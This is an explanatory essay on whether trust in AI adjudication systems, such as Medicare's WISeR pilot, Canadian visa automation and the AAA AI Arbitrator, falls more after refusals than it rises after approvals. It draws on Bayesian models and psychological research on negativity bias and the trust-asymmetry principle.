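# How trust in AI decision-makers responds to favourable and adverse outcomes

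## Trust, outcomes and the people an AI decision affects

Government agencies, health insurers and arbitration bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide people's claims, or to draft decisions that a person then signs. Suppose two patients in Ohio have back pain and are on traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Their doctors ask for advance approval of a steroid injection into the spine. One company handles both requests with the same software and coverage rules, but approves one and refuses the other. Medicare has handled requests for this kind of injection in roughly this way in six states since January 2026.

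A patient whose request is approved will probably trust the system a little more afterwards, and one whose request is refused will probably trust it a little less. If a refusal lowers trust more than an approval raises it (a trust asymmetry), a system that approves half of all requests and decides every one correctly would still lose trust overall, and its overseers could mistake the loss for a sign of bad decisions. If the two changes are the same size, a drop in average trust is better evidence that refusals have become more common or that decisions have got worse.

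An AI decision-maker is an AI system or algorithm whose output settles a matter about a person, whether or not a human signs off on it. Adjudication is the narrower task of deciding a claim or dispute by applying rules to the facts of a case. Deciding the Medicare requests is adjudication because reviewers compare a medical record with written coverage rules. An algorithm that assigns seminar topics to students is also an AI decision-maker, but it does not adjudicate, because no student has a right to one topic over another.

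### Three systems at work in late 2026

The Medicare pilot is called WISeR, for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, hired six technology companies to review requests for procedures it considers prone to fraud or waste, and invited them to use AI. CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031. When it announced the pilot, CMS (2025) said that licensed clinicians, "not machines", would make the final decision that a request fails the coverage requirements, and its payment rules require a clinician to review every refusal. But TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes critics who expect clinicians with heavy workloads to defer to the software, which psychologists call automation bias.

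Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), lets its software approve an applicant's eligibility but never refuse an application. IRCC began sorting online visitor-visa applications from China and India by machine in 2018 and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to its parliamentary briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. These models automatically approve the eligibility part of certain straightforward applications. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the tool used for visitor records, which let visitors stay in Canada longer. The tool approves eligibility in the most routine cases, using rules that officers wrote and rules that machine learning drew from past files. Every other case goes to an officer, without a recommendation to refuse. An officer also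 runs the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision.

The nearest thing to a machine judge is the AI Arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation that administers private dispute resolution. In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court, and the ruling is called an award. The AAA's launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limited the service to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. By late 2026 its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, also offered the service for commercial disputes. Both parties must opt in. They upload their arguments and evidence, the software summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The software then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator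 reviews, edits and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft.

A human signs every award, and the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes that person responsible for catching the software's mistakes too. But Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* pointed out in March 2026 that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how thorough the review must be. The AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026 report that it had just fixed a defect that let arbitrators move on to the sums of money before they had completed the required feedback on the key issues. So an arbitrator can sign an award without fully reviewing it, even where the operator wants a full review. The same notes restrict the platform to monetary claims and exclude binding arbitration in California.

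The system is also new. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's article, states that the service had not issued its first award as of March 2026. The AAA advertises resolution times 20–25% shorter than usual, but it gave the same figure for "early testing" in October 2025, before the launch. Until the service issues awards, it has no losing parties whose trust researchers could measure, which is one reason why research on AI adjudication has to rely so heavily on experiments.

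The Medicare and Canadian arrangements both guarantee human involvement in refusals but not in approvals. CMS's promises about clinicians concern refusals, so an approval may have come from software alone, and in Canada the software can find an applicant eligible but not ineligible. If refused people in these programmes turn out to trust the system less than approved people do, the gap will reflect the result and also, to some unknown degree, the difference in who decided.

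### Who is doing the trusting

The decision subject is the person whose case the system decides, such as a patient, a visa applicant or a party to an arbitration. The operator is someone who uses the system in their work, such as a reviewing clinician, an immigration officer or an arbitrator. The onlooker hears about the decisions but has no case of their own. These three may well judge the same system differently, because they see different things and have different things to lose.

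Operators see many cases, and they can compare the software's output with the file and overrule it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), which presents a survey by the AAA and the legal research company Jus Mundi, reports significantly greater trust among arbitration professionals who regularly use AI than among those who do not. This comparison doesn't establish that trust grows with experience, because people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to start using it. The AAA also has an AI product to sell. Even if experience does build trust among professionals, they gain that experience by using AI as a tool, which is very different from having it rule against them.

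A person affected by a decision typically sees one case, and mostly just its result. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that visa applicants cannot tell whether a human decided, and describes a study in which automated sorting shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. Applicants in that position have a view of the department, but they can hardly trust or distrust the sorting tool itself.

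Onlookers depend on the news to learn about an AI's decisions. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reported on letters in which CMS confronted four of the six WISeR companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. A reader in Oregon, where the pilot does not run, may learn about WISeR from that article and never hear of a routine approval.

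Some people do not fit neatly into any of the three descriptions. A doctor who files a Medicare request for an injection has a stake in the decision, although it is the patient who goes without the injection if the request is denied. Unlike the patient, the doctor also sees many of these decisions.

Much of the research on public trust in AI concerns people who have, at most, seen an AI decision affect someone else. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. Of these, 99 were about AI in general rather than a particular use, and nearly 60% relied on surveys. People who rate "AI" on a questionnaire usually have not recently lost anything because of an AI decision, so their ratings are a poor guide to how a refusal affects the person who receives it.

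### What counts as trust

Trust is the willingness to expose oneself to another party's decisions because one expects that party to be competent and honest. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) follow a 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues and divide this expectation into three parts: ability (competence), integrity (adherence to principles) and benevolence (the intent to do good).

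The refused patient in Ohio could doubt ability, integrity or benevolence without doubting the other two. Doubting ability would mean doubting that the software had read the medical record properly. Doubts about integrity would concern whether the company had applied the published coverage rules or something else. The company's pay is relevant to that second doubt. Hanson cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that CMS calculates the pay from requests that did not end in a paid claim. A patient who learns this may still think the software competent but distrust the refusal. CMS does withhold the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, which should lessen this concern somewhat. Software has no intentions, so doubts about benevolence would in practice be about the company and CMS.

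Trustworthiness is how much trust the decision-maker deserves, regardless of how much people trust it. Measuring it takes something like an audit, in which independent clinicians reread a sample of the files and count the errors. Asking patients can't measure it. People may trust a decision-maker less or more than it deserves, and both do harm, because people may contest sound decisions or put up with bad ones.

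Several other things lie close to trust, and researchers often measure one of them and write about another.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can part from trust |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness | How just a person finds the result, the procedure, the treatment or the explanation | The refused patient thinks the procedure even-handed but the software careless |
| Satisfaction | How pleased a person is with what happened | The approved patient is delighted, yet would not want the same software to rule on heart surgery |
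| Acceptance of a decision | Whether a person complies with it or leaves it unchallenged | The refused patient does not appeal, because an appeal looks like too much work |
| Reliance on advice | Whether an operator follows the system's recommendation | The clinician follows it because forty more files are waiting |

Esch and colleagues measured most of these separately in a field experiment with 329 students at a German university whose courses were assigning presentation and project topics. In some courses the lecturer claimed to have matched students to topics, and in others the lecturer credited an AI. The same algorithm did the matching in every course. The students then rated four kinds of fairness, as well as trust, satisfaction and outrage, on scales from 1 to 5. The 88 students who believed that an AI had chosen and had heard nothing about whether the process was fair gave average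 ratings of 3.08 for the fairness of the procedure, 4.14 for the fairness of their personal treatment, 3.72 for trust and 3.50 for satisfaction. The questions differ in wording, so the exact gaps are only a rough guide. Still, a researcher who had asked only about the procedure and reported the answer as "trust" would have described noticeably less positive students than one who had asked about personal treatment.

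Biały and colleagues found that writers on AI often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The papers in their collection use the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, although only around 10% focus on trust specifically. "Acceptance" is also ambiguous, because it can mean accepting AI or accepting a ruling. Biały and colleagues define it as a willingness to use AI. A visa applicant does not have that choice, but can accept or contest a ruling.

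Whether a study finds an asymmetry could depend on what it measures. Satisfaction might fall sharply after a refusal while trust barely changes, and a study that treated the two as interchangeable would then report a large loss of trust that had not occurred.

### A favourable decision need not be a correct one

A favourable outcome gives the subject what they wanted and an adverse outcome refuses it. Neither term settles whether the decision was right. Esch and colleagues measured favourability by asking students how favourable the allocation was for them personally, and they warn against reading the replies as an objective measure of quality. In adjudication there are rules to check a decision against, so every outcome falls into one of four cells. With the injection requests as examples:

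| | The rules support the claim | The rules do not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Granted** | *Rightly granted:* the record contains everything that the rules require, and the company approves | *Wrongly granted:* the record lacks a required test, and the company approves anyway |
| **Refused** | *Wrongly refused:* the record contains the required test, but the software misses that page and the clinician signs the refusal | *Rightly refused:* the patient has a condition that the rules exclude, and the company refuses |

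Mistakes like the missed page are plausible. The July 2026 notes from the American Arbitration Association (AAA) list a known fault in which the case page may wrongly show that a claimant submitted no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on that page alone could reject a good claim. The AAA asks users who see the error to contact it so that it can confirm the arbitrator has the relevant information.

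People affected by an AI's decision always know whether it went in their favour, but they often don't know whether it was correct. Suppose a company uses software to decide 1,000 requests from patients, of which 700 meet the rules, and the software is right on 95% of the requests that meet the rules and 95% of those that don't. It rightly grants 665 requests and wrongly grants 15, and it rightly refuses 285 and wrongly refuses 35. About 11% of the refusals are then mistakes (35 of 320), against about 2% of the approvals (15 of 680). A refused patient who knows only the result therefore has more reason to suspect an error than an approved patient does, even though the software is equally accurate on both kinds of request. If only 300 of the 1,000 requests met the rules, about 2% of the refusals and 11% of the approvals would be mistakes. So when trust falls further after refusals than it rises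 after approvals, some of the difference may be a sensible inference rather than a bias, and how much depends on the share of requests that met the rules.

That number is hard to obtain. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country. In the first six months of the pilot, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level and the other targeted services by 19.5%. They counted treatments that hospitals and clinics billed, so the drop may also include injections that doctors stopped requesting, which belong in none of the four cells. Neprash said that they could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary", even though their data covered more than 310 million patient records,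 and a patient with one refusal letter has far less information to judge by.

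## What it means for trust to fall more than it rises

Imagine a survey of everyone in Ohio whose request for a spinal injection has gone through the Medicare pilot. Researchers ask them to rate their trust in the system from 0 to 100. Approved patients average 70 and refused patients average 50. A reader could easily conclude that refusals damage trust more than approvals build it, but this survey can't show that, because nobody asked the patients what they thought before they had a decision. Several histories would produce the same two averages:

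| Average trust before any decision | Rise after approval | Fall after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 15 | 5 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 65 | 5 | 15 |

Only the bottom row contains a trust asymmetry. In the top row approvals move trust three times as far as refusals do.

### Three findings that look alike

The 20-point difference between approved and refused patients is a winner–loser gap. Researchers can detect such a gap by surveying people once, after the decisions, and every row of the table is compatible with it. A trust asymmetry requires the fall in trust to exceed the rise, with both measured from the same baseline.

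Comparing AI with human decision-makers can also suggest an asymmetry that isn't there, if people trusted the two differently to begin with. Suppose human reviewers handle a similar set of requests, and trust in them averages 70 among approved patients and 58 among refused patients. The winner–loser gap is 12 points for the humans and 20 for the AI. Approved patients rate both the same, so the AI's larger gap seems to come entirely from its refusals. But if average trust before any decision was 64 for the humans and 60 for the AI, then trust moved by 6 points in either direction for the humans and by 10 for the AI. The AI's decisions have larger effects on trust, but neither decider shows an asymmetry.

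Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, called a person's general level of trust "baseline trust" and the change that new information brings "marginal trust". They complained that most research had measured baseline trust. Trust asymmetry is a claim about marginal trust, so a study has to observe the change, either by questioning the same people before and after a decision or by comparing people who have received a decision with people who have not.

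In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, a broad review of psychological research, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) looked especially for studies with a neutral group. They describe one by Leary and colleagues that also compared volunteers' self-esteem with their own earlier scores. The volunteers disclosed things about themselves to a listener. Some then learned that the listener liked or accepted them, some learned the opposite, and some received no feedback. Self-esteem fell among the rejected volunteers and did not change significantly in the other two groups. If Leary and colleagues had compared only the final scores of the accepted and rejected volunteers, they would have found a gap without knowing which group had changed.

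Both methods have drawbacks outside the laboratory. People who have recently rated their trust may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent. An agency could use people with pending requests as its neutral group, but difficult cases tend to stay pending longer, and waiting may itself lower trust.

The need for a common baseline is easy to overlook. Baumeister and colleagues cite a 1961 study by Bolster and Springbett, which found that job interviewers inclined to hire someone needed 3.8 unfavourable pieces of information to change their minds, whereas those inclined to reject needed 8.8 favourable ones. But the two groups began on opposite sides of the decision, and those inclined to reject may simply have held firmer opinions.

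Whether trust falls more than it rises could also depend on when researchers measure it. A diary study by Sheldon, Ryan and Reis, also in the review, found that a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable carry-over. If trust behaves the same way, a survey on the day of the decision might find that trust rises and falls by equal amounts, while a survey a month later might find a larger fall because the rise had faded.

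### When the rating scale runs out

A ceiling effect occurs when people near the top of a scale have little room to give a higher rating. The German students' average trust rating, for instance, was 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it could rise by at most 1.28 points but fall by up to 2.72.

An average below the top of the scale can hide people who are already at the top and cannot report a rise in trust. Suppose five people rate their trust at 5, the highest rating, and five rate it at 3, so that the average is 4. A favourable decision increases everyone's trust by the equivalent of one point, and an adverse decision reduces it by the same amount. The favourable decision raises the average rating by only half a point, because the people at 5 cannot go higher, while the adverse decision lowers it by a full point. The researchers would report a fall twice the size of the rise, even though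 people's feelings moved equally in both directions. People at the bottom of the scale cannot report a fall, so a study of a widely distrusted system could miss a real asymmetry.

Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting how many people chose the highest and lowest ratings and repeating the analysis on those who started in the middle. They can also ask people directly how much an event would raise or lower their trust, as Paul Slovic did in his 1993 study of nuclear power plants, but people then have to predict their own reactions.

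Trust can also be measured from what people do. In *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008), 152 students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as canoeing and mining, with advice from two sources. One source's errors were typically about four times as large as the other's. The students learned this from feedback over 16 estimates, then made 16 more without feedback. On a scale of relative trust, where 0.5 meant equal trust in both sources and 1 meant trust in the better source alone, the weight students gave to the better source's advice was 0.61 when that source was a government agency and 0.58 when it was a consumer organisation. Their stated trust was only 0.57 and 0.55. Ratings therefore reflected the difference in quality less than behaviour did, so ratings of an AI decision-maker could understate how far trust has moved in either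 direction.

### How far trust should fall without any bias

Trust can fall more after an adverse outcome than it rises after a favourable one partly because people are making sensible inferences. To detect a bias, researchers therefore need to know how large the difference would be if people were unbiased.

A standard tool for this is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which represents an uncertain belief about a rate, such as how often a decision-maker is right. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) interprets a and b as the numbers of successes and failures that a person expects before dealing with the other party. The person's estimate of reliability is the mean, a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b.

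If n = a + b, a failure lowers the mean from a/n to a/(n + 1), a fall of a/[n(n + 1)]. A success raises it from a/n to (a + 1)/(n + 1), a rise of b/[n(n + 1)]. The ratio of the fall to the rise is a/b.

| Starting belief | Estimate | After one success | After one failure | Fall ÷ rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.818 | 0.727 | 4 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.20 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0.25 |

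The person in the top row expects eight successes in ten, so a failure surprises them more than a success does. Their trust falls four times as far after a failure as it rises after a success, even though each result counts as one observation. The distrustful person in the bottom row is more surprised by a success, so their trust rises four times as far as it falls.

Even with these unequal steps, trust stays the same on average as long as failures occur as often as the person expected. With Beta(8, 2), trust starts at 0.80, and the person expects a rise of 0.018 with probability 0.8 and a fall of 0.073 with probability 0.2, so the expected change is zero.

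Expected rises and falls in trust cancel out for any consistent belief, with or without a Beta distribution. If a patient expected that a decision would, on average, leave them trusting the system less, they would have reason to trust it less already. The chance of a favourable outcome times the rise must therefore equal the chance of an adverse outcome times the fall, so the unbiased ratio of fall to rise equals the person's prior odds of a favourable outcome. A patient who thought approval 80% likely should show a ratio of 4, and one who thought it 50% likely should show a ratio of 1. Researchers can test for bias by asking people beforehand how likely they think a favourable outcome is and comparing the observed ratio with those odds.

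Bias is a departure from this benchmark. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) represents bias by giving successes and failures separate weights. If a failure counts as two observations and a success as one, the person with Beta(8, 2) falls to 0.667 after a failure, and the ratio of fall to rise is 7.3 instead of 4. The ratio is 1.8 instead of 1 for Beta(5, 5), and 0.46 instead of 0.25 for Beta(2, 8). The person with Beta(2, 8) gives failures double weight, yet their trust still rises more after a success than it falls after a failure. Finding that trust falls more than it rises is therefore weak evidence of bias if the people studied are trusting, and not finding this is weak evidence against bias if they are distrustful.

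The parameters also reflect how settled a belief is. Someone with Beta(80, 20) has the same estimate and the same fall-to-rise ratio of 4 as someone with Beta(8, 2), but a single failure lowers their estimate by less than 0.01. A long and mostly good record protects trust by making both the rise and the fall smaller.

### Fixed steps and the break-even share

Everyday talk about fragile trust usually assumes something cruder, namely that a refusal always costs more points than an approval earns. Let a favourable decision add s points and an adverse one remove k × s points, whatever the person thought before. If a share q of decisions is adverse, the average change per decision is

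(1 − q) × s − q × k × s = s × [1 − q(1 + k)].

Average trust falls once q exceeds 1/(1 + k).

| Fall as a multiple of the rise (k) | Adverse share above which trust erodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |

If a refusal lowers trust more than an approval raises it (k above 1), a system that rightly refuses half of all requests will lower average trust. For example, if each approval raises trust by 2 points and each refusal lowers it by 4, trust falls by an average of one point per request.

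The formula needs an accurate value of k, which researchers sometimes assume instead of measuring. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) reports a simulation of trust with separate rates of loss and gain. Across 78,125 parameter settings, the ratio of the two rates ran from 1 to 9, with a median of 3, so the break-even share ranged from 50% down to 10%. The modellers chose these settings, so the range doesn't show how people vary.

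Fixed steps and the Beta model agree at one failure rate. For a person with Beta(8, 2), a failure lowers trust four times as much as a success raises it, and a k of 4 gives a break-even share of 20%, which is the failure rate this person expects. The two models diverge when failures become more common. If a doctor starts at 0.80, has 30 of 100 requests refused and counts every refusal as a failure, the doctor's estimate in the Beta model ends at 78/110, or 0.71, and settles near 0.70 if the pattern continues. With fixed steps of 1 point up and 4 points down on a 100-point scale, the doctor's trust drops from 80 to 30 and would keep falling if the pattern continued.

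The fixed-step model is hard to believe as a description of long-run trust. Eiser and White point out that if people gave up on an institution after one bad experience, trust would soon disappear, yet trust in public institutions levelled out after a steep decline between the 1950s and the 1970s. But most patients get only one decision, and for a single round of decisions the break-even formula is a fair approximation, provided that someone has measured k among people with similar expectations.

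### When a refusal is evidence at all

The doctor in that example treated every refusal as a failure, which is a mistake if some of the refusals were correct. A refused patient has to judge what the refusal implies about the decision-maker, and that judgment depends on how strong the patient thinks their own case is.

Suppose the patient thinks the system is either reliable, deciding 95% of cases correctly, or poor, deciding 60% correctly. The patient puts the chance that it is reliable at 80% and is 90% sure that the coverage rules support their request.

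- **If the system is reliable**, the patient loses when they are right about the rules and the system errs (0.9 × 0.05), or when they are wrong and the system is correct (0.1 × 0.95). The total is 0.14.
- **If the system is poor**, the same sum is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.42.

Losing is three times as likely with a poor system. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is reliable after a refusal is 0.8 × 0.14 divided by (0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.42), which is 0.57. After an approval the same calculation gives 0.86. The patient's trust falls by 0.23 or rises by 0.06. Other levels of confidence produce very different results:

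| How sure the patient is of their case | Trust after losing (from 0.80) | Trust after winning (from 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.57 |

A patient with no idea whether the rules support their request learns nothing about the system from the result, because both kinds of system would refuse them half the time. In the bottom row, the patient is fairly sure that their request breaks the rules, so they should trust the system less after an approval, since it has probably made a mistake. Few people may reason that way about a decision in their favour, and researchers could test whether they do.

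Refused patients should also become less confident in their own case. The patient who began 90% sure of their case should be only 55% sure after the refusal. A study that measures only trust will miss this change, which may affect a good deal whether the patient appeals.

In this model, overconfidence can lower average trust even when patients give bad news no extra weight and draw reasonable conclusions from what they believe about their cases. If every patient is 90% sure of winning but only half win, average trust drops from 0.80 to about 0.71.

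With Beta(2, 8), low trust was enough to reverse the asymmetry, but here the patient must expect to lose. A patient who gives the system only a 20% chance of being reliable, but is 90% sure of their case, still expects to win, because even the poor system is right 60% of the time. Their trust falls by 0.12 after a refusal and rises by 0.07 after an approval.

The model assumes that a poor system makes mistakes in both directions equally. Many patients will instead worry that the company refuses requests because refusing is profitable. If the poor system refuses 80% of requests whatever the rules require, a refusal lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.71 even for a patient who is 50% sure they deserve approval, and an approval raises it to 0.91. So a refusal can be evidence of a biased system even to someone who has no idea whether they deserved approval.

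### Why people might go beyond the evidence

Negativity bias is the most familiar explanation for a fall that exceeds the benchmark. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divide it into four forms, two of which are relevant to trust. Negative potency means that a bad event has a stronger effect than a good event of the same objective size. This form applies to a patient who receives only one decision. Negativity dominance means that a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. For example, someone might feel that losing $100 is as bad as winning $150 is good, yet feel worse off when both happen. This form applies to a patient whose first injection the company approves and whose second it refuses.

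Psychologists have good evidence for both, at least for impressions of people. In a 1965 experiment recounted by Baumeister and colleagues, Norman Anderson described imaginary people using favourable and unfavourable traits that were equally far from neutral. All-bad descriptions moved people's overall ratings further from the midpoint than all-good ones did, and in mixed descriptions the bad traits counted for more than they would in a simple average. Baumeister and colleagues think this tendency evolved because ignoring a danger even once can be fatal, while missing an opportunity rarely is.

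Researchers disagree about how universal the effect is. Baumeister and colleagues found hardly any exceptions, and in the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of the reviewers said that no genuine exception had turned up since. Rozin and Royzman accept that exceptions exist but consider them a minority. They also warn that potency is hard to demonstrate without a common unit such as money. There is no obvious unit for comparing an approved injection with a refused one.

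Loss aversion is a narrower idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. People judge results against a reference point, and a loss from that point affects them more than an equal gain. The reference point may be what the person expected, in which case a patient who was 80% sure of approval has little to gain from approval and much to lose from refusal. In a simple version, feelings depend on the distance from the expected result, and losses count double. The fall for that patient is then eight times the rise, twice the benchmark ratio of 4. For a patient who thought approval only 20% likely, the fall is half the rise.

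A study by Medvec and Savitsky, also in the review by Baumeister and colleagues, is consistent with this. Students who had just missed a higher grade were dissatisfied and those who had just reached one were pleased, but just missing had the larger effect. Satisfaction with a grade is different from trust in the examiner, so loss aversion explains a fall in trust only if disappointment with an outcome also lowers people's opinion of whoever made the decision. Rozin and Royzman also note that loss aversion doesn't always occur.

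John Skowronski and Donal Carlston proposed that the weight of bad evidence depends on the trait being judged. Honest people seldom steal, but dishonest people often behave honestly, so one theft reveals more than one honest act. For ability, a brilliant act reveals more than a stupid one, because clever people sometimes do stupid things but stupid people can't do brilliant ones. Baumeister and colleagues report that experiments confirmed both patterns when people predicted someone's future behaviour.

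This suggests that refusing the patient will reduce trust most when the refusal looks like a way for the company to protect its income, and should reduce it less when it looks like an unintended software error. The positive half of the theory offers an AI decision-maker limited help, because approving a routine injection does not show outstanding ability. Twyman and colleagues found that students relied more on advisers who shared their values and, separately, on advisers who were more accurate, which gives some reason to distinguish motives from ability.

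The reversal may disappear when a survey asks about trust in general, because in a study by Martijn and colleagues, bad information dominated people's overall impression of someone whether it concerned morality or ability. The extra weight of dishonesty may also be confined to serious cases. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* reports four studies with Italian and American participants. For moderate behaviour, participants expected a moral person to slip more often than they expected an immoral person to behave well. If people already expect a fair decision-maker to be somewhat unfair at times, a mildly unfair refusal should do limited harm to trust.

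When people interpret news to fit their prior attitudes, trust follows the opposite pattern from the Beta model. Eiser and White argue that people dismiss bad news about someone they trust as unreliable or exceptional, and do the same with good news about someone they distrust. Trust would then rise further than it falls among trusting people, and the reverse would be true among distrustful people. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found largely this pattern in a British survey about genetically modified food, although bad news still affected undecided people more than good news did.

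If trusting people lose only a little trust after a failure, that isn't enough to establish confirmation bias, since a person whose prior is Beta(80, 20) would also barely react to one failure. Researchers would have to show that the fall is small compared with the rise after a success.

Some recent experiments found the opposite. In *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating*, Li, Daunizeau and colleagues (2026) gave British participants with managerial experience a few pieces of information a day for six days about an imaginary employee and a holiday house. The information began mostly good and turned bad, or the reverse. The researchers defined bias as the difference between participants' daily ratings and those of an unbiased observer who updates a Beta distribution. Participants gave too much weight to information that contradicted their first impression,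 although the researchers had expected confirmation bias. The effect was somewhat stronger when a good impression turned bad. The pattern appeared in the first study, with 86 participants, and again in the second, with 97.

However, the participants had no history with the employee or the house, so the experiments can't rule out confirmation where attitudes are old and strong, as they may be towards health insurers or AI. Most of the bad behaviour was also immoral, so by Skowronski and Carlston's reasoning it should weigh more anyway.

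People may also blame the decision-maker to protect their opinion of themselves. Baumeister and colleagues describe a study in which students considered favourable feedback from teachers more accurate than unfavourable feedback. In another study, people who had failed at a task rated failure as more common among others than a no-feedback group did, while people who had succeeded showed no such shift. A claimant who loses could similarly decide that the software is careless. After a win, they can credit the strength of their case and give the system little credit.

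*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports a similar asymmetry among people who used an automated aid in a recognition task. Trust fell more after the aid failed if the final result was also bad, and the study suggests that users gave the aid too little credit for some of its correct advice to protect their self-esteem. If this explanation is right, the asymmetry should be larger when a decision reflects on the person, as with a job application, than when it does not, as with a spine scan.

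These explanations make different predictions for people who trust the decision-maker and expect to win and for people who distrust it and expect to lose:

| Explanation | Trusts it and expects to win | Distrusts it and expects to lose | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | Larger fall, in line with the odds of winning | Larger rise | The ratio follows the odds people gave beforehand |
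| Negativity bias | Larger fall than those odds justify | Smaller rise relative to the fall than the odds justify | Onlookers show it too |
| Loss aversion | Large fall and very little rise | Small fall and a noticeable rise | Higher stakes make the fall larger |
| Evidence of dishonesty | Large fall if the refusal looks dishonest | Approvals do little to restore trust | The effect shrinks if the refusal looks like an honest mistake |
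| Confirmation of attitudes | Larger rise | Larger fall | The direction depends on prior attitude |
| Protecting self-regard | Larger fall | Larger fall | Onlookers don't show it |

People who trust a system and expect to win are the least informative group to study, because almost every explanation predicts that their trust will fall more after a loss than it rises after a win. The explanations' predictions differ more for people who expect to lose, and for how decision subjects compare with onlookers who read about the same case. An experiment could distinguish most of the explanations if it recorded each person's expected chance of winning, assigned the outcomes at random and included both decision subjects and onlookers.

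## Evidence from risk managers and the police

Most of what researchers know about trust asymmetry comes from studies of hazardous industries and the police that began long before companies used AI to review claims. These settings differ from adjudication because a family living near a reactor has made no claim for its managers to decide, and many police encounters don't end in a ruling. But the police studies include large surveys of people who had dealt with an authority in person, and in a few of them researchers questioned the same people before and after the encounter.

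### News about a nuclear plant

In 1993 Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, reported a test with 103 college students. The students imagined a large nuclear power plant in their community and read 45 short news items about how its managers ran it. Some items were good news, such as the plant reporting no safety problems in the past year, and others were bad news, such as officials covering up a potential safety problem. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the managers, then rated the strength of the effect from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful).

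Respondents chose 7 far more often for the bad items. The only good item that had much effect described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic called this pattern the asymmetry principle, meaning that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He suggested that bad events are more noticeable, because an accident has a date and a place while good management is mostly uneventful. He also thought that people give bad events more weight, find sources of bad news more credible, and avoid those they distrust, so they never have the experiences that might change their minds.

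The good and bad items were probably not equally strong. A cover-up is rare and deliberate, whereas most people expect a nuclear plant to go a year without safety problems. On the no-bias benchmark, a resident who thinks a trouble-free year is 95% likely should lose 19 times as much trust after a year with a problem as they gain after a year without one. One pair of items was more evenly matched. The county medical examiner reported that people near the plant were healthier than the regional average in one version, and less healthy in the other. Even here, poor health suggests that the plant is making people ill, while few people would credit the plant for good health.

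Counting only the 7s can also exaggerate a difference, since two sets of ratings with similar averages may differ a lot at the top of the scale. The ratings from Slovic's students therefore show that the bad news on his list would lower trust more than the good news would raise it, but they don't establish the general principle he drew from them.

Later researchers asked whether the effect of news depends on how much people already trust the industry. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys, one about the nuclear industry and one about the food industry. People who distrusted the industry reported less trust than others after both bad and good news. But they had less trust to begin with, so the news may have changed both groups' trust equally. The nuclear survey gives a better clue because participants also rated how informative and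 how positive each news item was. Compared with trusting people, distrustful people rated the bad news as more informative and the good news as less positive. They also rated bad news as more informative than good news.

If prior attitudes shape how people react to news, the average reaction depends on who is in the sample. In Poortinga and Pidgeon's study of 396 British respondents, bad news about genetically modified food affected trust more than good news did on average, as in Slovic's study, but British opinion leaned against the technology. Suppose supporters gain 2 points of trust from good news and lose 1 from bad, while opponents gain 1 and lose 2. In a sample with 70% opponents, good news would raise average trust by 1.3 points and bad news would lower it by 1.7. A sample with 70% supporters would show the opposite pattern. The undecided respondents therefore matter most, because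 they had no leaning that could explain an asymmetry. They still reacted more to bad news.

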